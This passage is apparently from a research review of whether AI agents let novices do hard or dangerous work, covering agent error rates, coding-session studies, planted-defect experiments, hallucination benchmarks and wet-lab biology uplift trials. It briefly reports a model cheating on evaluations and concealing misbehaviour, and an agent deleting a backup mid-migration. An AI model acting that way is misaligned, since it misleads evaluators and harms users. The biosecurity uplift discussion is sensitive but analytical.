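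The final answer can also mislead. In 26 of 58 failed runs by one agent system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent coordinating the work. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that none of the agents had written.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Returning an agent to a saved point may not be enough to correct an early mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or rule that the restored agent would have followed again.

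Restoring an agent to a saved point also doesn't undo the changes it made elsewhere. In the simulated company, the account would still have had the wrong name. In some current systems, a restored agent may repeat actions it had already taken, including payments. An agent can also remove the saved point by taking steps in the wrong order. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an agent that was moving a database and deleted the backup before the transfer had finished.

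Such damage also weakens the argument that users can make up for an agent's failures by running it again. Evaluators reset the test machine between runs, but outside of testing, a first attempt may have used up the money or locked the account, and a user who doesn't know what the agent changed can't undo it.

### Whole projects

A project usually has a vaguer goal than a benchmark task, and somebody has to accept the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real paid freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

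The same results show that a time horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to performance on other kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models on which the software estimate of a working week is based, produced acceptable work on only about 21% of the freelance projects.

Agents working alone still fail at most projects, succeeding at 41.3% of them. If a larger task required three such projects to succeed, and their outcomes were independent, it would succeed about 7% of the time. The user could repeat the failed parts, but would first have to identify them. In the index, people who could judge professional work identified the failures.

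When agents fail a project, they have usually still completed part of it. In the best official OSWorld 2.0 result that Ma and colleagues list, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of tasks but averaged 54.8% with partial credit. An experienced user can often finish the rest, so a half-finished job may save them a day. It may be worth nothing to a novice, particularly if the missing half is the part they could not have done themselves.

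Recent models have not closed this gap in office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

Professional quality can be too strict a test for dangerous tasks. A freelance client may reject a film for clumsy editing or a report for poor layout, but someone breaking into a computer does not need elegant code. The score is more informative about tasks where a small defect ruins the result. For such tasks, a 41.3% success rate leaves unskilled users with a serious obstacle. But the rate rose from 2.5% in about a year, so it would be unwise to count on that obstacle for long.

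### Tests without opponents or consequences

The cybersecurity tasks in METR's suite, like its other tasks, are self-contained problems with results that a program can check. An agent that needs forty attempts to find one that works gets full marks on a test that scores only the result. On a real network, the thirty-nine failed attempts might alert staff, who could close an account or disconnect a machine.

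Early mistakes would probably also hurt an agent's chances more when defenders are present. The agent that renamed its account did so in a simulated company, where no administrator questioned why Alex Turner had two accounts. With defenders present, an agent has to avoid even errors that don't affect the technical task, and a success rate from an undefended test doesn't measure whether it can avoid them.

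Tests also make agents look weaker than they might be in use. METR limits the time and the amount of text an agent may use per run, and it scores every task in the suite. An attacker can allow more time and text for a promising target and drop the others. The hacker with the 1,200 targets would have scored poorly on any benchmark, so an average over a fixed set of tasks is a poor measure of what such an attacker can achieve.

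The agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a good deal about the evaluation environment, cheating, and concealing misbehaviour. If an agent passes some tests by finding a hidden answer, those successes would not carry over to a real operation, where there is no such answer to find.

If an agent repeatedly fails an undefended test with a generous budget, it is unlikely to manage the same task against people trying to stop it, at least until the model or its surrounding software improves. If it passes, it can carry out the technical steps, and any remaining protection has to come from the defenders, the consequences of a visible mistake, or the user's inability to direct the agent.

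## Whether novices can find and fix an agent's mistakes

Coding agents provide the most evidence on how much a user's knowledge helps when an agent makes a mistake, because many people use them and the transcripts record both the user's requests and the agent's actions.

### Records of 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. The study excluded automated use, so in every session a person and the agent took turns. A typical session had about four turns, and each message from the user led to around ten actions by the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

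The researchers could not question or test the users, so a Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user more often corrected the agent or was corrected by it. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice a case it gets wrong.

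The researchers used other classifiers, also models reading transcripts, to rate whether the person had achieved their goal and how strong the evidence was. A session counted as a verified success if it was classified as successful and contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests. The researchers dropped the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal. To avoid comparing easy jobs with hard ones, they estimated the effect of expertise among sessions that matched on type of work, estimated value, month, subject and whether the user had a software occupation.

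| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91% to 92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80% to 81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone else) |

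A session counted as hitting trouble if the transcript contained clear signs of failure, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. It counted as abandoned if it then failed without anyone writing a line of code.

Many sessions produced something useful but no hard evidence of it, so the low rates of verified success don't mean that most sessions failed. Novices reached verified success a little less than half as often as experts overall, but only about a quarter as often once something had gone wrong. Part of the experts' advantage therefore seems to be that they can rescue a session. The abandonment figures are harder to apply to dangerous tasks, because a determined person might persist where someone with a hobby project gives up, though they would still need to work out what is wrong.

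### Some knowledge of the problem, but not a programmer's job

Most of the gain from expertise comes between novice and intermediate, and going from intermediate to expert adds little. But a user's occupation makes little difference. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%, and that five-point gap stayed the same over the seven months as both groups improved. Each of the ten largest occupations was within seven percentage points of software workers in these sessions, and managers did slightly better than software workers.

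So users need some understanding of the problem, but they don't need to be programmers. The first finding suggests that inexperience is still a barrier, and the second suggests that a person's job or training is a poor guide to whether they face it. Someone who understands a dangerous task but has never written code may get nearly as much from an agent as a professional developer would, while a developer who knows nothing about the task may struggle. Novices also only need to become competent, not expert. How long that takes surely varies a lot between fields, and coding sessions offer little evidence about it.

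*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) gives a small example. Vibe coding means making software by describing it to a model instead of writing the code. One of the paper's authors, a professor of primary school studies who isn't a programmer, used an AI tool to build an app for managing school trips, then tested it and corrected its bugs. The tool made significant mistakes, but the problem came from her own workplace, so she was well placed to notice when the app handled a trip wrongly. By Anthropic's definition, she probably wasn't a novice at the task.

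### Does expertise cause the difference?

Anthropic inferred expertise from the same transcripts that it used to judge success, so the two measures may not be independent. If the agent misunderstands something obscure and the session goes badly, the user may flounder and look like a novice, though the same person might look assured in a session that goes well. Asking the agent to run tests also raises a user's expertise rating and produces the passing tests that count as hard evidence of success, so some of the difference in verified success may come from better record-keeping.

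The looser measure helps separate these explanations because partial success requires no tests. By that measure, 23% of novice sessions failed completely, compared with 8% to 9% of sessions with users rated intermediate or above. Missing evidence can't explain a gap that large, but some of it could still arise because a bad session affects the user's rating. Experts may also pick better-defined problems within the same category of work, which the controls would not detect.

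Other errors would make the true gap larger than the measured one. The classifiers treated a user's explicit approval as a sign of success, and a novice who can't see a fault may well thank the agent for broken work. Nobody checked whether the results held up after the session.

In the 2026 survey *From Prompting to Verification*, however, non-developers, novices and professionals reported similar rates of abandoning AI-written code that had become too messy or buggy. This may be because each group attempts projects suited to its abilities, whereas Anthropic compared similar tasks. People also can't report faults they never noticed. Experiments avoid most of these problems by giving everyone the same tasks and planting the faults in advance.

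### Experiments with planted errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) analysed how 36 people each handled six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two others it made an error that caused the supplied checks to fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two it introduced a silent defect, which broke one of the stated requirements but passed the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

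One task was to compute a running total of a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginners' figure could easily be far off, because there were only six of them and it amounts to about two defects out of twelve. Even the beginners could read and write simple Python, so someone with no programming knowledge would probably have done worse. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating does not seem to replace knowledge of the work.

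In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 of those they did only something generic, such as asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect. Five times they failed to see what the evidence meant, and four times they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

Participants were also usually confident in the result even when the defect remained, so they had little reason to ask for help. In 34 of these 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

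Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Dissanayake and colleagues caution that practice may explain part of this increase. A visible failure also seemed to make people briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people. If the pattern holds up, an agent that usually succeeds would be harder to supervise than one that often fails, and users would check less as models improve.

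Better displays of an agent's work may improve people's speed at finding errors more than their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people searched records of agents operating computers for errors and found them faster with a redesigned interface. But *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that an interface meant to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

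Even experts can miss an AI system's mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that evaluates teaching videos, then asked experts to review it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they rarely changed their own ratings. Reviewing someone else's finished work is difficult in itself, and novices have to do it without an expert's knowledge.

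Telling people that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to help much, because most already know. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found high awareness of such mistakes. Many said they checked AI output, for instance by comparing it with other online sources.

### Guesses that look like knowledge

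Users can at least test a program by running it. They have to judge many factual statements by whether they sound right, and a language model can write a guess as fluently as a fact it has learned. For example, one model might put the heating value of coal coke, a fuel used in steelmaking, at 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, which is correct, while another puts it at 28.0 million. Someone in the trade might find the second figure odd, but to anyone else both look equally precise.

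The example comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built to measure what models know and how often they guess. The questions are meant to be so difficult that only an expert in the field would know the answers. Models get no tools or reference material, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then sorts the responses into correct, partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The hallucination rate is

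i / (p + i + a)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the model's responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and admissions that it didn't know.

The version in use in autumn 2026 has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported the lowest rate, 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

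The rate counts wrong answers only among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, or roughly 5% of the total, so about one in fourteen of the answers it gave was wrong. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm's scores imply about 65% correct and 17% wrong, or about one wrong answer in five. Both calculations ignore partially correct answers. Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly, but a novice who believed all its answers would have believed more than three times as many false statements.

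Guessing may not decline steadily as models improve. On the previous version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate of guessing fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra is more knowledgeable than GPT-6 Astra, yet its rate is higher. The large differences between companies suggest that guessing depends partly on how developers train their models, so a novice can reduce the problem by choosing a different model.

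An agent with web access can also look things up, so these rates probably overstate how often it would guess in practice. Jackson and colleagues point out that being able to search is not enough, because a model that misjudges what it knows may fail to use its tools when it needs them. The user could also search, but a long job may rest on hundreds of factual claims, and a novice has little basis for deciding which to doubt.

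### Agents that test and repair their own work

Users' inability to find an agent's mistakes matters less if the agent finds them itself, because a repair has the same effect in the compounding formula whoever makes it.

Agents seem to be taking over the work of finding and fixing mistakes. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an earlier observation of a user without professional training who pasted 31 error messages in a row into an AI tool without trying to understand them. Current agents do automatically what that user did by hand. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. This may be because agents were leaving fewer faults behind, but people were also turning to other kinds of work, such as data analysis and writing.

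A novice can also ask a second model to check the first. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested whether leading models and two commercial review tools could find 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93, because different systems missed different errors. Someone who knows nothing about psychology could get the same benefit by running several models and combining their objections.

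Acting on the objections would be harder. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a novice given a long list of possible faults may be unable to tell which are real. An unnecessary repair can break something that worked. A user could ask the models to agree on which faults are real, but would then be relying on their judgement again.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where the researcher had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting something false. Omissions are also hard for novices to spot, because they don't know what should be there and nothing on the page looks wrong. Newer models don't always leave out less than older ones. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of answering questions about software, and Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to the model omitting key facts more often.

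An agent's checks can also test the wrong thing. Some participants in the Python experiment asked the agent to write tests for its own code. If the agent has misread the request, its tests may contain the same misreading, and the faulty code will pass. One commentator, Mowshowitz (2026), makes a related complaint about one model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly but poor at working out what the user wanted. A second model checking the work can compare it only with what the user wrote down, and a novice is likely to leave out requirements that an experienced person would include.

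Anthropic's researchers suggest that if expert users' advantage begins to shrink, models are probably starting to supply the judgement that users now bring. Their data end in April 2026, before the current models came out, so the advantage may already be smaller than they measured.

### Clear feedback and delayed feedback

The evidence is more consistent when tasks are grouped by how soon an error becomes visible and to whom. Each kind of fault below could occur on the small club's website.

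| When the fault appears | Example | What the agent can do | What a novice can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, with an error message | A page fails to load | Read the message and attempt a repair | See the problem and ask for a repair |
| At once, but only to someone who knows the right result | The total of a member's fees ignores refunds | Catch it if its tests include a refund | Catch it only by working out what the total should be |
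| Much later | The backups turn out to be unusable | Try restoring one in advance | Usually nothing until the club needs a backup |
| Perhaps never | The history page gives a wrong date | Compare several sources | Wait for a reader to complain |

In the first row, the user's ignorance hardly matters, because the computer reports the fault and the agent can keep trying until the error message goes away. Improvements in self-repair help most with these tasks. The second row covers the silent defects that beginners mostly missed. In the last two rows, the agent may never receive a signal that anything is wrong, even if it could easily fix the fault.

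Programming spans all four rows, even though people often describe it as a field with clear feedback. Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to its maintainers, so the coding benchmark that Artificial Analysis (2026) added to its index in October grades an agent's change by whether a project's maintainer would accept it.

Dangerous tasks differ in how quickly mistakes become visible. An agent can check within seconds whether a login worked, but the effect of wrong advice in a laboratory may take weeks to appear. The agent can't correct a laboratory mistake until someone notices and describes it, and a novice may do both badly.

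People can also improve the feedback. Once someone who understands a task writes a good automatic test for it, anybody can run the test and get an error message for a fault that only an expert would have noticed. Such tests are easy to copy, so in software the protection that came from needing an expert can disappear for everyone at once. Feedback on physical work is slower to improve, because somebody has to build and run the measuring equipment, and some processes take weeks however good the equipment is.

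How much a hidden fault matters also depends on what the user wants. A club needs its website to work for years, so unusable backups will probably hurt it eventually. Someone who needs a program to run only once may never encounter its hidden faults. But some faults harm the user without affecting the task, such as a setting that exposes the user's files to the internet. A novice has no reason to look for such a fault if the job finishes and every test passes.

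## Laboratory trials with untrained people

An agent can do all the typing in a coding job, but in a wet lab a person still does the manual work. An experiment can therefore fail because the model gave bad advice, because the person followed good advice badly, or because neither could work out what had gone wrong. Written tests measure only the advice, which already looked strong by early 2025. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account by one of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial (METR, 2026). Nobody knew whether such a model would let a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

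### Eight weeks in a stocked laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that trial in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues reported the results. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and on average they attended 37.

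Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. A preliminary exercise covered measuring small volumes of liquid, and a final one covered measuring genetic material.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training, and an inventory that included both the materials they needed and others they didn't. They could attempt a task as often as they liked. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert, and they forbade participants to study the techniques between sessions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

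The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and switch between them. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so they can't explain the result. Everyone had also taken a four-hour course in using AI models before the researchers assigned the groups.

### What the novices completed

| Outcome | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
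| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The researchers had chosen completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome in advance, and AI made no detectable difference to it. But there were only nine successes in total, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, points out that the chances of success on each of the three tasks multiply together, as they do across the steps of an agent's job.

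Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had also expected higher rates than the trial found. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. The result is good evidence against the very large effect that the researchers had planned for, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

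AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. For all participants, the difference had a P value of 0.059 on a one-sided test for improvement, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among people with near-full attendance, it was 0.025. That analysis dropped people who left early, but the losses were almost equal, 13 from the AI group and 12 from the other, so the result is less likely to be skewed by one group losing more of its weaker members. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

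In a post hoc analysis, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%.

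The same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, even though the AI group had completed them slightly less often. The estimate also draws on results from the other tasks, which is reasonable if AI helps with all of them to a similar degree. The chat transcripts suggest that AI helped more with some tasks than with others. AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

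Completion rates also don't show how far people got. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed every step except the last one in assembling DNA. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. A longer trial would have turned some of that progress into completed tasks if people had run out of time, but it might have changed little if they were stuck.

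Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This makes sense because much of the work consists of movements and judging whether something looks right, and a video can show both.

Some participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although a model can give more information about a failed experiment if it has a picture of it. The co-author's account for METR gives this as one reason the trial might understate what AI can do, because a trial measures the model and the user's skill with it together. But neither heavier use nor the number of pictures predicted success at growing cells, so it isn't clear that these participants would have done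 better by using the models more.

### Bad plans and unskilled hands

Someone can carry out a plan competently and still fail at the bench because the plan was hopeless. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how often this had happened. The study was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation.

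Participants began with a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill. They had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable way of joining them. Both choices can be made at a computer, where a model ought to be most useful.

The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to assemble the DNA correctly, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recounted, using the notebooks to identify which materials each person had used in their last attempt.

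| AI group, DNA assembly | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials, or in the reanalysis a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Assembled the DNA correctly | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among people in the second row | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were following a plan that couldn't have worked however skillfully they carried it out, while the other 17 had a workable plan.

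If a better model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA, twice as many as did. That is probably too optimistic, because people who find the right plan are likely to be more careful at the bench too, and Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% only as a possible rate. Even so, this step could have held down the trial's headline figure. Completing all three core tasks required assembling the DNA, so at most 12 people in the AI group could have done so, whatever help they had with the other two.

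The recount also gives some evidence on whether novices notice bad advice. Participants could have the DNA they made checked and get the result within a day. Yet 31 people were still using an unworkable plan in their last attempt before they gave up or the eight weeks ran out. Some may never have got far enough to have anything checked. Others presumably learned that something was wrong but couldn't trace it to a decision they had made at the computer. Similarly, some people in the Python experiment saw a fault but couldn't repair it, though each try in the laboratory took far longer.

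The evidence does not show that AI caused these failures. The reanalysis covers only the AI group, and Hong and colleagues found that people with the internet alone requested the correct materials about as often. The AI users made their first requests sooner, so the models of mid-2025 seem to have made people faster at this step but no more accurate.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and cope much better with poorly written questions. The second improvement matters a good deal for novices, who often don't know the right terms or which details to mention. The researchers expect that a trial with current models could find more uplift.

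Better advice about the plan would mostly help people like the 31, while people like the 17 need a model that can diagnose what went wrong from whatever they can show it. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a benchmark for roughly this ability, which tests how well agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that older benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. A beginner's results are likely to be even messier.

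### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial had results more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

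On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. The gap opened on the second day. Nearly everyone had passed the first, and everyone who reached the third passed that too. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt. (The paper gives the final total without AI as three of five, but its own description adds up to two.)

With groups this small, three against one is weak evidence that AI helped. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that favourable to AI about 26% of the time. Experts also helped people in both groups who got stuck, so the completion rates don't show what novices can do alone. The Los Alamos team calls the study a pilot and doesn't claim a statistically significant effect.

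Its observations of how people used the models are more useful. In early sessions the volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but they found it distracting, and it tended to tell them to press a red button on equipment that had none. A skilled technician would ignore that instruction at once, but someone who has never seen the machine may spend a while looking for the button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve these problems, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

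The team doubts that such trials should aim for statistical significance, because people vary so much and so few can take part. It would rather record in detail where each person gets stuck. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial supports at least part of that view, since the notebooks explained something the completion rates had obscured. But without the larger trial's comparison group, nobody would know how much novices can manage with the internet alone. The co-author writing for METR says this was a major point of disagreement before the trial.

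### Novices at the computer, and models without them

Novices gain much more from AI when the tasks involve no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems that they could solve entirely on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, using AI for some questions and not for others. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, were assigned to work either with or without AI and typically did one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

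Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about three and a half times what it was without. Novices with AI did better than those without on seven of the eight question sets. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

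The exception among the eight was a long design task, where novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they gave all participants the key scientific paper. If so, AI helps novices elsewhere partly by finding the right source, and it helps less when they already have that source. The comparison is also flawed because the human participants accidentally missed part of the instructions.

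Zhang and colleagues also ran the models on their own. On most of the tests that allowed a comparison, the best model alone did better than the novices using models, so the user was often the bottleneck for this kind of work. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. On another set of laboratory questions, the scores were 61% and 42%.

Two tests were exceptions. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41%, about the same as the average model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, they scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model. The second result is doubtful, because some participants came across the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

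Novices may make a model's answers worse by overruling them. About 83% of the novices tried to verify what they read, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. They didn't assign anyone to defer, so this may partly reflect who chose to, but it makes sense that someone who knows less than a model would usually do worse by overruling it.

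In the Active Site trial, by contrast, many participants would have done better to trust the models less when planning the DNA. Novices need to know which of these situations they are in, and their own confidence is a poor guide. When Zhang's participants were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% of the time without it. AI made their certainty a better guide to whether they were right, but still not a reliable one.

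If the user is the bottleneck, delegating the task to an AI agent removes it, at least when someone has already written the problem down clearly, as experts did for this study. Outside a study, the novice has to write the question, but Rodriguez and colleagues report better handling of poor questions, which would also make this less of an obstacle.

Zhang and colleagues also examined whether the models' safeguards had hindered participants. Nearly 90% of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty with them. This doesn't establish that safeguards are ineffective, because it relies on people mentioning problems, and the questions came from benchmarks rather than someone's actual plan. But it gives no reason to think that refusals lowered the scores much.

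### How much protection inexperience provides

Some people took the Active Site result to confirm that tacit knowledge keeps novices from doing dangerous biology. Others concluded that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. This disagreement stems from an older dispute about what tacit knowledge includes and how long it takes to acquire.

Scientists at SecureBio, who by their own count have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, think people rely far too much on the concept of tacit knowledge. They argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that the term lumps together skills that differ enormously in how hard they are to learn.

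| Skill | Time to learn, as Jia and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to equipment and local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that basic laboratory skills are a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only those skills. They say that the skills are well documented, that a beginner can become competent within weeks, and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological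 systems, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

Degrees and student competitions are imperfect evidence for this, however, because those students mostly learned from teachers who stood next to them and corrected them. The other side says a lone novice lacks exactly that help. The teenagers working at home are closer to the disputed case, but people tend to hear about the ones who succeeded.

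An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that AI-generated instructions can contain critical mistakes that a non-expert can't identify. Even perfect instructions would be hard for a novice to use, it argues, because they don't provide the manual skill or the experience needed to adjust to local conditions. Experts can interpret AI output better, but they still have to test it in the laboratory. On this view, analysts who treat tacit knowledge as a list of tips that someone could write down overlook the part that can't be written down.

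The best evidence for this side is historical. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, for example, a Soviet anthrax plant had the protocols but took five years to achieve production. The host of the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, introduces her as a leading voice on how both organisational problems and tacit knowledge have hampered states and terrorists. Second Thoughts adds that published procedures for most of the relevant techniques have been available for decades. If instructions were what people lacked, we might expect more attempts to have succeeded.

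Not all RAND researchers find this reassuring. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude from examples of model output that models can already guide motivated users through developing biological weapons. Those examples are evidence about the guidance, so someone who accepts the Georgetown article's argument could agree that the guidance is good and still doubt that a novice could carry it out.

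The Active Site trial provides evidence on part of this disagreement. Growing human cells was expected to be hard for beginners, because it requires careful handling and the ability to see whether the cells look healthy, and people usually learn it from a mentor. But more than half the participants managed it in eight weeks using only the internet. The result surprised Hong and colleagues, and it fits fairly well with Jia's estimate that basic skills take weeks to learn.

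The failures at assembling DNA, however, support the Georgetown article's first point, because novices followed bad plans and many never corrected them. The knowledge they lacked can be written down, so this is a weaker barrier than the article describes. It depends on the model making mistakes, and models have since become more accurate. The evidence that a lack of hands-on skill stops people is weaker than the headline result suggested, although 17 people with workable plans did fail.

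No trial of this kind can settle whether the simplest dangerous project needs only basic skills, because it would have to include the dangerous parts, which would be unethical. The Soviet example can't settle it either, because those scientists were trying to produce a weapon at a new plant, while Jia and colleagues have in mind someone attempting far less. People who agree about every number in the Active Site trial can therefore still disagree about the risk if they imagine different projects.

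### What a trial of delegation would add

All three studies used models that were available by mid-2025. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial alone. Participants got access to GPT-5 partway through and to another new model only in the last days.

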